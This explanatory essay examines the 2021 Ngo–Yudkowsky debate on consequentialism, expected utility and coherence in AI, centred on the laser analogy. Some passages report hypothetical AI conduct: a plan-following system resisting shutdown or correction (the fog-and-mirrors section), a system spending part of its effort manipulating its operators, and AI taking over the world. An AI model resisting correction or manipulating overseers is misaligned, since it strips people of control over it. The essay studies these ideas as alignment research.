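# Laser-like coherence and not very coherent consequentialism in AI systems

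## What do "consequentialism" and "coherence" mean when said of an AI system?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how coherently an AI system would pursue its goals. Every part of the system might work toward the same end, with no step undoing another. Or the system might usually achieve its goals but contradict itself and do some of the work twice, much as people and governments do. In this debate, consequentialism means choosing actions or plans because of the outcomes the chooser predicts from them. Moral philosophers use the same word for a theory of right and wrong, but a burglar who plans his route around a guard dog is a consequentialist in the AI sense regardless of his moral views. Coherence means that a system's choices, or its parts, fit together. That definition is vague, and people in the debate have made it precise in several different ways.

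The contrast took its present form in September 2021, when Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated by text chat. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make powerful AI safe, opened by saying that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Ngo, whom the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* list as a researcher at OpenAI, was less sure. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the difficulty of alignment on September 5 and 8. In a later session, which MIRI dates to September 14, they argued over whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism yields testable predictions. After the logs were published, Ngo and another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, briefly discussed in the comments on the September 14 log whether consequentialism and coherence are the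 same thing.

### Consequentialism as a search

Yudkowsky thought his usual vocabulary had confused people, so on September 5 he tried a plainer description. He said many problems are about "searching for states that get fed into a result function", whose output a second function then scores. A chess program, for example, takes a possible move (the input), works out the position that would follow (the result) and scores that position. It does this for many moves and plays one that scores highly. A satnav does the same with routes and journey times.

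None of this requires words or conscious deliberation. Yudkowsky said that a human placed in different environments gets food in each of them, so something inside the human must in effect be searching for the muscle movements that lead to food. He called a cat a "baby consequentialist" on the same grounds, though nobody could point to the part of the cat that does the searching. Each time the cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change in ways that later help it catch mice. Humans do this too, and they also search explicitly through imagined plans. Ngo contrasted such searching with the visual cortex, which recognises a mouse without looking for a high-scoring result, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed.

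A system could also act on rules, which Ngo and Yudkowsky called deontology, another term borrowed from ethics. Yudkowsky objected that this is impractical. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and a list of "if you observe this, do that" rules would need an unmanageable number of entries to match what a searcher works out on the spot. Ngo accepted this part of the argument.

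Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the word "consequentialist" covers. Ngo imagined a system that receives a hypothetical situation and writes down the best plan for it. He said that this system reasons about consequences but isn't itself a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose its outputs as a means to anything. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but he thought the difference was small, since anyone could turn it into the dangerous kind of agent just by giving it the actual world as its "hypothetical." Soares summed up Yudkowsky's view as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition." Yudkowsky's usage is therefore broader and includes much that Ngo would call only problem-solving skill.

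### Expected utility

Outcomes are rarely certain, so an agent has to consider both how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. The standard way to combine the two is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long road, which is always open, or a short road, which is open 60% of the time. Arriving early by the short road has a utility of 10 for the robot, and arriving late by the long road has a utility of 6. If the robot finds the short road blocked, it must turn back and arrives very late, which has a utility of 1. The expected utility of trying the short road is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, which is more than 6, so the robot takes the short road. If the chance of finding it open drops to 50%, the expected utility falls to 5.5 and the robot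 takes the long road.

Now imagine a robot that does the reverse, taking the short road when it is open half the time but the long road when the short one is open 60% of the time. No set of values fits both choices, unless the robot would rather arrive very late than early. Choices that no set of values fits are incoherent in the expected-utility sense. This test depends only on the choices, so it applies equally to a robot that never calculates expected utility.

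In his September 14 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he sees expected utility wherever something attaches "relative-planning-weights to paths through time", not only where a person explicitly assigns numbers to outcomes. He also predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will, by default, tend to give one set of weights to aspects of outcomes and another to possible futures, and will roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans.

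### One concept or two?

On September 14, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for an advance prediction from expected utility theory and got mostly everyday ones, such as that people want some things more than others. In the comments, Wentworth offered a more specific prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B into A, because its surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. Wentworth predicted that it should not waste energy running both reactions at once. More generally, he predicted that one should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell's metabolism such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. He had seen no experimental results either way. Ngo called the prediction a very useful example.

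Wentworth considered consequentialism distinct from expected utility, which he took to be the property Yudkowsky called "coherence" or "laser-like". He thought each could occur without the other.

His example of coherence without consequentialism was the conservative vector field from physics. A vector field gives every point in space an arrow, such as the direction and strength of a force. The field is conservative if the work the force does between two points is the same by every path. Gravity is conservative, so carrying a ball from a valley to a ridge takes the same work against gravity by a steep track as by a winding one, and the total for a round trip is zero. Physicists can therefore give each point one number, its potential energy, and calculate the force from how that number changes from place to place. Utilities have the same form, with one number for each option and nothing to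 gain by going round in a circle. Yet the ball makes no predictions and has no goals. A whirlpool is not conservative, because the current gives a floating cork another push on every lap. No single number per point can describe that, just as no ranking fits a person who will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea (a "money pump").

An agent can be consequentialist without being very coherent if it has "tons of resources", in Wentworth's phrase, because it can then reach its goal without being very efficient. For example, suppose a rich couple is building a house. She tells the builders to put up a wall, he has them take it down, and they pay for the kitchen twice, but they still have a house at the end of the year.

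Wentworth distinguished consequentialism from coherence, but he expected consequentialism to tend to produce approximately coherent utilities, and thought this was one of the main ways such utilities arise in practice. He was not sure that Yudkowsky would accept the distinction. He knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky means by consequentialism, and without one it is hard to check whether two people mean the same thing by the word.

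| | One set of values fits the behaviour | No one set of values fits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts because of predicted outcomes** | The delivery robot that always takes the road with the higher expected utility | The rich couple who get their house built while reversing each other's orders |
| **Does not act because of predicted outcomes** | A ball rolling under gravity | An automated phone menu whose options send the caller round in a circle |

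Ngo replied that he thought Yudkowsky would see one deep concept of consequentialism, very closely related to expected utility theory, and "not very coherent consequentialism" as a distorted reflection of it. On that view, the couple would be a poor copy of the kind of agent the robot is, and would get their house only to the extent that the copy is good. Ngo recalled Yudkowsky saying that he had taken up the word "consequentialism" mainly because people kept misunderstanding "expected utility maximisation". Ngo said he did not know enough about the vector fields to comment but doubted that they were a good example. Another reader replied that the claim was only that the two share the same mathematics.

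The logs support Ngo's reading of Yudkowsky fairly well. On September 8 Yudkowsky said that humans contain "fragments of consequentialism", and that what humans do works only insofar as those fragments shadow the real thing. On September 14 he described "consequentialism" as a step down from the more technical "expected utility". Whether or not he is right about minds, these remarks show where he and Wentworth disagree. Wentworth treats consequentialism and coherence as separate properties, so a designer or a training process might in principle increase one and leave the other low, while Yudkowsky, as Ngo reads him, treats them as a single property.

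### Four senses of coherence

Wentworth's remark ties coherence to expected utility. People also use the word in other senses, and evidence about coherence in one sense is easily mistaken for evidence about coherence in another.

*Choice consistency* is the sense of coherence tied to expected utility. An agent has it if its choices fit one set of preferences, so that no sequence of trades leaves it worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky's example of a failure is a shopper who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. The shopper ends up with one apple fewer, though each trade may have looked fine at the time.

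*Coordination of parts* means that a system's separate pieces of reasoning and action serve the same end. A cat that crosses a room without tripping over its own legs has it, and Yudkowsky's comparison with laser light conveys this sense of coherence. He doesn't separate it from choice consistency, apparently on purpose. When Ngo asked what it means for different parts of one's thoughts to work well together, Yudkowsky replied with the apples and oranges example. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A rowing crew may keep perfect time and still never land the boat, because their captain prefers the north shore to the island, the island to the south shore, and the south shore to the north. A minister's final decisions may consistently follow the same ranking even though the ministry's departments spend half their effort blocking one another.

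*Persistence* is keeping to the same goal over a long task or across situations. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why has briefly lost it. Ngo raised this sense on September 5, when he imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. He said it might be excellent at finding patterns in the data but would lose coherence and forget what it was doing if run for a week or a month, as the language model GPT-3 did over longer stretches of text. His explanation was that long-term memory is a separate skill, which nobody had trained the system to have. Such a system could still make consistent choices and have well-coordinated parts during any one afternoon. Conversely, a stamp collector may stay devoted to one collection for forty years but make inconsistent choices, regularly selling stamps and then buying them back at a higher price.

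*Error consistency* comes from statistics. A system has it if it makes the same mistake on every attempt, and lacks it if its mistakes differ at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of how AI models fail, uses the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

and defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. Bathroom scales show how it works. You weigh 70 kg. One scale reads 72 every morning, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its error is 4. Another reads 68 on half the mornings and 72 on the rest. It is right on average, with a bias of 0 and a variance of 4, and its error is again 4. The two scales are equally inaccurate by this measure, but the error-incoherence of the one that always reads 72 is 0, and that of the one that wavers is 1.

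The scale that always reads 72 is coherent in this sense, even though it is wrong every time. This kind of coherence also depends on a standard outside the system, in this case your true weight, whereas choice consistency depends only on whether the choices agree with one another. A system that consistently pursued a goal its makers never intended could pass every test of choice consistency, and by the makers' standard its failures would be nearly all bias. Persistence in pursuing a goal doesn't guarantee this kind of coherence, since an archer may aim at the same bull's-eye all afternoon while her arrows land all over the target.

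The rich couple lack choice consistency and coordination of parts, but they have enough money to cover the cost of both. Money would not so easily make up for a lack of persistence. If they forgot in the second week that they were building a house, it would not get finished on any budget unless a builder kept reminding them.

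## What does the comparison with a laser say, and where does it fail?

The comparison comes from the first published dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky. On September 8, 2021, Yudkowsky described someone doing a long calculation without a mistake. The person has many separate thoughts, which branch and rejoin, and the last is still true and still about numbers. Yudkowsky found this remarkable, since the thoughts could have drifted to politics. Each step only has to stand in the right relation to its neighbours, and nothing in the person's head checks it against all the numbers there are. When each step does, he wrote, the pieces of reasoning all point the same way, "like photons in a laser lasing", although "there's no internal mechanism that enforces the global coherence at every point".

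He then applied the same idea to choices. The steps of a calculation agree because they are all true of the same numbers, the ones described by the Peano axioms (a standard list of basic assumptions about whole numbers). He thought utility plays the same role for choices. A system that has learned not to make losing trades has small parts that fit together, though imperfectly, as if they served one set of values, and he thought this fit makes the system powerful.

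Ngo has called this "Nate's laser analogy", but the idea was Yudkowsky's, though much of the later wording is Soares's. In notes on the debate dated September 12, Soares attributed the comparison to Yudkowsky and then applied it to plans. A plan "lases" if its actions help one another, so a plan that includes a losing round of trades like the shopper's does not. Soares also wrote of "laser-like plans", an expression that Wentworth later credited to Yudkowsky. By September 14, in the second dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares and Yudkowsky were applying the comparison to whole AI systems. Soares spoke of "non-laserlike-systems" and Yudkowsky of a "laserlike world-ending system". Readers of the logs have since used the phrase "plans that lase".

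In Yudkowsky's version of the comparison, the photons stand for thoughts inside a mind, while in Soares's they stand for actions in a plan. Either can be coherent without the other. A committee may quarrel for a month and still produce a flawless railway timetable, and a clear-headed organiser with an out-of-date map may send two coaches down the same narrow lane from opposite ends.

Soares imagined asking GPT-3 for a detailed plan to save the world. He expected the plan to ignore circumstances, include impossible actions, and include actions that worked against one another. Only the last fault is a failure to "lase". The other two look more like ignorance, so a model could write much better plans mainly because it knew more.

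### How a laser works

"Laser" began as an acronym for "light amplification by stimulated emission of radiation". An atom can hold extra energy for a while and then give it off as a photon, the smallest unit of light. In a neon sign, each atom emits its photon at a random time and in a random direction. Physicists call this spontaneous emission, and it produces light waves whose crests and troughs don't line up.

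In stimulated emission, a photon passes an atom that already has extra energy, and the atom gives off a second photon with the same colour and direction, its wave in step with the first. Each photon can then set off another. Atoms without the extra energy absorb photons, so a typical laser needs a power supply, or "pump", to keep more atoms in the high-energy state than in the low one. Mirrors at each end reflect light back and forth, and it sets off more emission on every pass, while light travelling at an angle soon escapes through the side. One of the mirrors lets a little light through, which forms the beam.

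On each round trip the light gains photons from the atoms and loses some through the mirrors and in other ways. Suppose it loses 5%. If the atoms add only 4%, 100 photons become 100 × 1.04 × 0.95 = 98.8, and the light dies away except for what spontaneous emission keeps adding. If the atoms add 6%, 100 photons become 100.7. In a laser 30 cm long, light makes a thousand round trips in about two millionths of a second, and at that rate the 100 photons would become more than 100,000. The growth stops when the light takes energy from the atoms as fast as the pump supplies it. In this example the threshold is a gain of about 5.3%, above which the device produces a beam instead of a weak glow.

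The comparison suits Yudkowsky's purpose well in two respects. Each atom responds only to the light that reaches it, yet the whole beam ends up in step. The beam is also just as coherent if you turn the laser to face another wall, and in the same way a system's parts may fit together perfectly in the service of a terrible goal. Soares likewise said that if he saw a plan clever enough to force history down a narrow path, he would be fairly confident that it was "lasing" but not at all confident in which direction.

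The comparison is weaker in explaining how the agreement comes about. Photons in a laser match because each new one is in effect a copy of an earlier one, whereas the steps of a calculation agree because they are all true of the same numbers. Two accountants who have never met will get the same total from the same receipts for the same reason. Copying also spreads mistakes, so if one accountant copied the other's total, they would agree even if it was wrong.

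### Adding up the waves

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares put numbers on the comparison. The following illustration adds some to show how much difference being in step makes.

The brightness, or intensity, of light is proportional to the square of the wave's height. Suppose two waves each have a height of 1 and an intensity of 1. If they meet crest to crest, the combined height is 2 and the intensity is 4. If they meet crest to trough, they cancel and the intensity is 0. If their timing is unrelated, the intensity averages 2, the sum of their separate intensities.

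Now take N equal waves and let r, a number from 0 to 1, be their degree of agreement. One way to picture r is as the chance that a wave keeps to a common beat. Each wave does so or not independently of the others, and if it doesn't, its timing is random. Then

expected intensity = N + N(N − 1)r²

The first N is what the waves contribute one by one. The rest comes from pairs. Each of the N waves pairs with N − 1 others, and on average a pair adds something only if both of its waves keep to the beat, which has a probability of r × r. For 100 waves the formula gives:

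| Degree of agreement (r) | Expected intensity | Compared with unrelated waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | the same |
| 0.1 | 199 | about 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2,575 | about 26 times |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 times |

Even slight agreement doubles the intensity. Agreement matters more when there are more waves, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of waves. With 10,000 waves, an r of 0.1 makes the light about 101 times as bright as it would be if the waves were unrelated. If small pieces of reasoning added up in the same way, a large system could produce a strong combined effect from pieces that tended to agree only slightly.

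That would support Yudkowsky's view that imperfect coherence can still make a mind powerful. It would also support Ngo, who thought that early AI systems might surpass humans while still being far from the ideal. But these systems might not stay far from it. In the formula, raising coherence from 0.9 to 1 adds 1,881 to the intensity, 19 times as much as raising it from 0 to 0.1. Developers whose system followed this rule would have a strong reason to keep making it more coherent.

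But there is no obvious reason for reasoning to follow this rule, since the square in the formula comes from the way waves carry energy. Yudkowsky's example of a long calculation works differently, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. If a calculation has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 1 in 38,000. Slight coherence is therefore almost useless in a long calculation. In other tasks, coherence hardly matters. Ten people picking apples will get roughly ten times as many as one person, even if they dislike each other. So the value of coherence depends on the task, and the laser is an example of only one kind.

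### The floodlight and the laser pointer

Coherence concentrates energy but doesn't create it. When 100 waves meet in step, they make a spot 100 times as bright as they would with random phases, but they cancel elsewhere and leave other spots darker. Two waves that each have an intensity of 1 make bright bands of intensity 4 and dark bands of intensity 0 where they cross on a screen, and the average is still 2.

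A floodlight can emit far more light than a laser pointer. Suppose the floodlight emits 10 watts of light and the pointer a thousandth of a watt. The floodlight emits 10,000 times as much, but spreads it over a wall of 100 square metres, while all of the pointer's light lands on a dot of 3 square millimetres. The dot is more than 3,000 times as bright as the wall, but the floodlight is still better for lighting a car park. The rich couple building their house are like the floodlight because they can afford the waste.

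Saving the world, by contrast, seemed to Soares to require a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow band of outcomes, and a brighter floodlight doesn't help anyone hit a small, distant target. He guessed that Ngo might accept this point about lasers and still hope to save the world without them. He read Ngo as encouraged by AlphaGo, which plays Go, the GPT language models, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. All three had achieved a lot without anything close to a laser-like plan.

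Physics leaves some room for that hope, because the right lens can also focus ordinary light into a narrow beam without putting the waves in step. Lighthouses did this for well over a century before there were lasers. In their debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether people could do something comparable for AI, and Ngo suggested that less general systems might achieve much more if humans filled in the gaps for them. A lens can't make the lit spot brighter than the surface of the lamp. We can't tell from optics whether human help for AI systems has a similar limit.

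### Does coherence have a threshold?

In 2021, Soares expected AI to have something like the laser's threshold. He thought that the systems of the day, which he saw as memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns, would neither save nor destroy the world. He expected a "phase shift" when AI systems became able to make plans deep and laser-like enough to be dangerous, and thought the real difficulties of alignment would come after it. He admitted that GPT had already surprised him and that he might be surprised again, but he was confident enough to put almost none of his own effort into aligning the shallow kind of system. He suspected that other people, perhaps including Ngo, considered the phase shift unlikely, and that this was close to the main reason they disagreed with him.

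The question came up again on September 14, when Soares asked about a "half-capable" window, a period in which AI systems can do much more than shallow ones but are not yet laser-like and dangerous. He thought much of Ngo's hope lay in this window, because people could use the time to learn how to align AI in practice and might even save the world with the systems they had. Ngo gave this a thumbs-up. Soares also thought Yudkowsky was confident that humanity would not pass slowly through any such window. Yudkowsky was less confident than that, and replied that such a window was "allowed".

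He was firmer about the task of getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. He expected the first system able to do this to be a laser-like one that ends the world. He thought there might also be a way to do it without "lasers", but that it would come too late. He suggested that the task is so hard because the AI has to invent a whole field of engineering in a domain where fully detailed simulations take too much compute to run in large numbers. Ngo called that a pretty reasonable bar.

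The laser comparison can support either side of this dispute. When waves are added together, the intensity rises smoothly with r, without a threshold. A laser's threshold comes from feedback, in which light that is in step produces more light that is in step. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict a threshold in minds should be able to identify the corresponding feedback.

Reflection might give minds something like a laser's threshold, because a mind that notices and removes some of its own contradictions may get better at noticing the rest. Yudkowsky described explicit reflection as a possible later stage on the way to coherence. But he also said that knowing about utility functions makes very little difference to how effective people are, because people are so poor at reflecting on themselves. And he thought that human irregularities already start to settle down somewhere between the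 village idiot and Einstein, which sounds more like a gradual change than a threshold.

Even if there is a threshold, it needn't take anyone by surprise. An engineer can turn up a laser's pump slowly, measure the gain as she goes, and stop just before the beam appears. AI developers could do the same only if they had a good measure of coherence, knew roughly where the threshold was, and were willing to stop.

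### Fog, mirrors and "laser focus"

Soares also used the laser to explain why corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, may be hard to achieve. A plan that can reach a distant target has to overcome obstacles, just as a laser beam has to be refocused in fog and redirected when a mirror is in the way. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam with fog, and changing its plans is like deflecting the beam with a mirror. A corrigible AI would therefore have to overcome every other obstacle but still let people stop it or change its plans.

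Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", but added that he already knew why the point was true. He recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let you shut it down but wouldn't steer you into doing so, and all their proposals failed. The fog and mirrors illustrate a conclusion he had reached in other ways, so they don't add to the evidence for it.

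Soares apologised that the analogy was getting strained, and it was. Real laser light doesn't refocus itself in fog, and if a mirror deflects the beam, it doesn't turn back towards its target. Keeping it on target takes sensors to detect drift and motors to correct it, and the same equipment would work with an ordinary searchlight. What Soares described is therefore persistence, which doesn't depend on waves being in step. A system could have well-coordinated parts and still give up at the first obstacle.

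The everyday phrase "laser focus" causes a different confusion because it means single-mindedness. Some of the language in the dialogues encourages this reading, such as Yudkowsky's "point in the same direction" and Soares's narrow, distant target. But the comparison of thoughts with photons is about parts that fit together. Twenty villagers may be single-minded about finding a lost dog, yet so uncoordinated that they search the same field five times and trample the dog's tracks. A woman who divides her Saturday between her garden, her piano and her daughter isn't single-minded, but her plans may fit together perfectly.

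Maximising expected utility doesn't require single-mindedness either. A utility function can give weight to any number of things, provided the agent trades them off consistently. Laser light can also be coherent without being a single colour. The lasers that produce the shortest pulses emit thousands of slightly different colours at once, all locked in step, and the pulses are so short only because there are so many colours. An AI system could likewise care about thousands of different things and still be laser-like in Yudkowsky's sense.

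## What other comparisons have been used, and can a comparison settle the question?

The laser was one of several comparisons in the first dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had found that people rarely understood his general points when he just stated them. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story of students who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects, but didn't realise this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky thought people overlooked consequentialism in the same way and needed exercises to see it, though he didn't know which ones. Ngo suggested explaining it from as many angles as possible.

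Some of the comparisons Yudkowsky tried support different conclusions. His comparisons with an engine and a cat suggest that partial coherence is enough to get things done. His comparison with the atmosphere suggests that coherence rises with ability. Those with a car and a time machine suggest that the danger comes from the task, whatever kind of mind performs it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

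### Engines and cats

A heat engine, such as a steam engine, takes heat from something hot, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that there is a limit to how much work it can do. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat it can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. If the steam is at 600 kelvin and the cooling water at 300, the limit is 50%. Physicists call an engine that reaches the limit a Carnot engine. Real engines fall short because of friction and leaks, but they obey the same laws, which also rule out a perpetual motion machine.

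Yudkowsky compared people who hope for a powerful AI that isn't consequentialist to inventors of perpetual motion machines. When he talked them out of one design, they came back with a more complicated one whose flaw was harder to see. He imagined such an inventor asking why his engine should obey thermodynamics when it isn't one of the Carnot engines in the textbook. Thermodynamics applies to other engines too, and Yudkowsky thought the theory of ideal agents similarly applies to humans, who have only fragments of consequentialism.

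This comparison shows that a theory of ideal agents isn't irrelevant to a system just because the system isn't ideal. But it leaves out how far from ideal a useful system can be. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, which pumped water out of mines, turned 1% or less of the energy in their coal into work. Mine owners bought them anyway, because coal is cheap at a coal mine. These engines were like Wentworth's consequentialist with "tons of resources". Engineers can also measure an engine against Carnot's limit, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a mind falls short of ideal coherence.

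It is unclear where to look for coherence in a cat. Ngo suggested that most of a cat's consequentialism lies between the part of the brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves the legs. Yudkowsky warned that this approach can fail badly, since someone could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and not find it. The pounce may involve no search, only reflexes that earlier hits and misses have adjusted.

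The cat is a better comparison than the laser for how the parts of an AI come to work together. A laser's photons match because they are copied from one another, but a cat's reflexes work together because the same results have shaped them all, which is roughly how training shapes a neural network. This coordination can be narrow, though, and the same reflexes may keep a cat chasing a laser pointer's dot for ten minutes. Yudkowsky accepted that, as far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans that span many domains, and he thought this was partly why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

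### The thinning atmosphere

Yudkowsky thought that human quirks fade as ability increases, much as an aeroplane leaves most turbulence below it when it climbs high enough. He thought this fading already begins towards Einstein's level. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who knew about utility functions and helped to generalise them. Yudkowsky said that von Neumann's great achievements were not those of a specialist who put all his intelligence into mathematics and never formed an opinion about politics or wondered whether he had a utility function.

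Ngo pointed out that people's goals and styles of reasoning vary greatly with the culture they grow up in, which seemed odd if consequentialism is as robust as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things", and that if creatures that worked even worse could build computers, they would be having this conversation instead. Ngo thought this supported his own view, because if the consequentialists we know at about the human level have many oddities, AI systems near that level are more likely to have them than Yudkowsky supposed. Ngo later called the appeal to von Neumann one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's argument.

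The von Neumann example is weak because he is one man, and anyone who helps to develop the theory of utility will have thought about utility. It doesn't follow that he acted more consistently than other people, and he was a notoriously bad driver. The comparison with air also makes the trend look better established than it is. Air pressure halves with roughly every five and a half kilometres of height, so a pilot can work out how much air is left at any altitude, but nobody has such a rule for quirks.

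Ngo and Yudkowsky were also thinking about different levels of capability, so each could be right about the level he had in mind. Ngo cared about the first systems above the human level, because he hoped they could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would have to be noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering, the design of machines on the scale of molecules, to do anything that would save the world.

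### Red cars, blue cars and a time machine

An AI that has learned to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones, even if nobody trained it to. Yudkowsky used this comparison to explain why he doubted that developers would get an AI that is brilliant at science but has no talent for taking over the world. He thought the two skills had too much in common, so separating them was unlikely, though not impossible, in the first such system that training happens to find. The comparison covers only what a system is able to do, since he also accepted that someone might try to build an AI that could drive blue cars but refused to.

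The car comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that paint makes no difference to driving. But a person who can drive a red car can't necessarily fly a red helicopter. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether doing science and taking over the world differ only superficially. Ngo said that people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

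Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable question when Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting protein shapes, which AlphaFold does. Yudkowsky said that if the two involved the same kind of thinking, which he didn't believe, people might be able to design nanomachines safely with a later AlphaFold.

Yudkowsky asked people to picture a faulty time machine that has no desires and doesn't think, but whose outputs are whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If the future with the most paperclips is one in which its operators are dead, its outputs will lead to that future. The idea grew out of an unpublished story he wrote in 2002–2003, in which events had to form a consistent loop through time. The loop killed the people who had built the time machine because they would otherwise have prevented it. Yudkowsky said he needed the loop as a third example, after human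 intelligence and evolution, to grasp optimisation in general.

The time machine comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must be safe if it has no feelings or ambitions, but it doesn't help predict how coherent an AI will be, because the time machine has no parts that could work against one another and its search never fails. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be far less powerful than the time machine, which could do the equivalent of buying winning lottery tickets. He used the comparison partly to stop people from imagining superintelligences as stupid, and said that it hadn't worked.

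Ngo was interested in systems between today's AI and the time machine. He asked whether developers could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the assigned problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. There is no such division in the time machine, but he thought a trained system might treat the two as different activities, just as humans have evolved to do with moving about and thinking. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines. He cared about how hard the system had to work to find the plan, and his example of a perfectly safe program for saving the world was one that does none of that work and just prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!"

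If the danger lies in the task, we need to know which tasks are dangerous. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, returned to the question of why goal-directedness seems so pervasive. In the comments, a reader suggested to Ngo that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the world. Chess is easy and isolated. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the world at every step, so it would probably take a dangerous system. Ngo said this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than one half or ten times as high. The time machine comparison can't answer that question, because no task is hard for a time machine.

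### A crisp abstraction or an evocative metaphor?

Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions on September 14 because he worried that people who find an elegant theory that fits what they already know tend to overestimate how well the evidence supports it. He thought that making predictions that could turn out false was about the only reliable protection.

Yudkowsky replied that this standard would also rule out good explanations of familiar facts. For example, evolutionary psychologists can explain why people enjoy sex, though a sceptic can object that everybody already knew that. Without evolution, he argued, there would be no reason to expect organisms to enjoy sex rather than rolling down hills. He thought expected utility was at least as basic, and asked whether Ngo considered addition a deep theory. Ngo did, and said that numbers, addition and probability had all led to successful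 new predictions.

For probability, Ngo's example was the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent chance events usually follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, though he thought that would be cheap. A reader later made a serious case for one such claim. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, many methods rely on the Bellman equation:

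value of a state = immediate reward + expected value of what follows the best available action

Programs that adjust their estimates to fit this equation have learned to play Atari games. Ngo found the example helpful but wanted to think about it more. The example shows that the theory is useful to engineers who build it into a program, but not that a network will come to follow the theory when nobody has built it in.

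In the comments, Ngo said that he wanted to distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Expected utility is well defined in very limited, artificial settings, but he wasn't sure it was a theory outside them. He compared using it there to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows, though he admitted some exaggeration. He also compared Yudkowsky's claims to reflexivity, the investor George Soros's idea that people's beliefs about a market change the market itself. If Soros told him that something followed from reflexivity, Ngo would have no way to check, and he felt much the same about Yudkowsky's claims. He likened asking for a prediction to asking for a bet, because it would show whether Yudkowsky could derive anything from his idea before he knew the answer.

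Yudkowsky thought Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity makes claims about the world, and astronomers could confirm it by finding Neptune. Arithmetic and probability are tools for organising what we observe, and we don't judge them by whether they help us discover new planets. He said we should ask how we know that something in the world is close to such an abstraction.

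Whether expected utility theory fits trained networks is a better question than whether the theory has made impressive predictions, but it is also harder for Yudkowsky to answer. Two apples and two more make four apples, but two drops of water and two more may make one puddle. Addition is still correct, but someone has to check that things stay separate before using it to count them. Similarly, someone has to check whether expected utility theory fits trained networks, however simple the theory is.

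Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He said that if the debate had been about thermodynamics, he would have called the proposal a perpetual motion machine and ended the discussion. Instead, he had a strong view of how things looked and kept watching for a miracle. So by his own account, his case about AI was weaker than the physics he compared it with.

### What would count against the theory?

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, worried that a theory like Yudkowsky's or Wentworth's could survive any failed prediction, and he wanted to know which parts could turn out wrong. Another commenter, Vaniver, defended the theory by comparing it to Carnot's limit on engine efficiency. If an engine seemed to beat the limit, he would suspect a hidden source of energy before he doubted thermodynamics, though enough such engines could change his mind.

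A reader then pointed out that Carnot's limit applies only to *heat* engines. An electric motor doesn't run on heat, so it can turn more than 90% of the energy it receives into work without breaking any physical law. Shimi made much the same point about theories in general. A theory may be true and useful in many places but not suit the case at hand, so anyone who applies it to a new domain needs to justify doing so.

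The commenter dxu replied that some theories follow so directly from more basic facts that, once you understand them, you can't coherently imagine them false. For example, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation of energy follows from the laws of physics staying the same over time. A critic of conservation of energy would have to find a mistake in her proof or show that the laws do change. Likewise, dxu thought, anyone who rejects a comparison between evolution and AI should identify a specific difference and show that it undermines the conclusion.

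Shimi called this the first clear explanation he had seen of such theories, and tentatively agreed. Ngo thought it put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He said people who followed that rule would also have to accept deep theories linking AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics.

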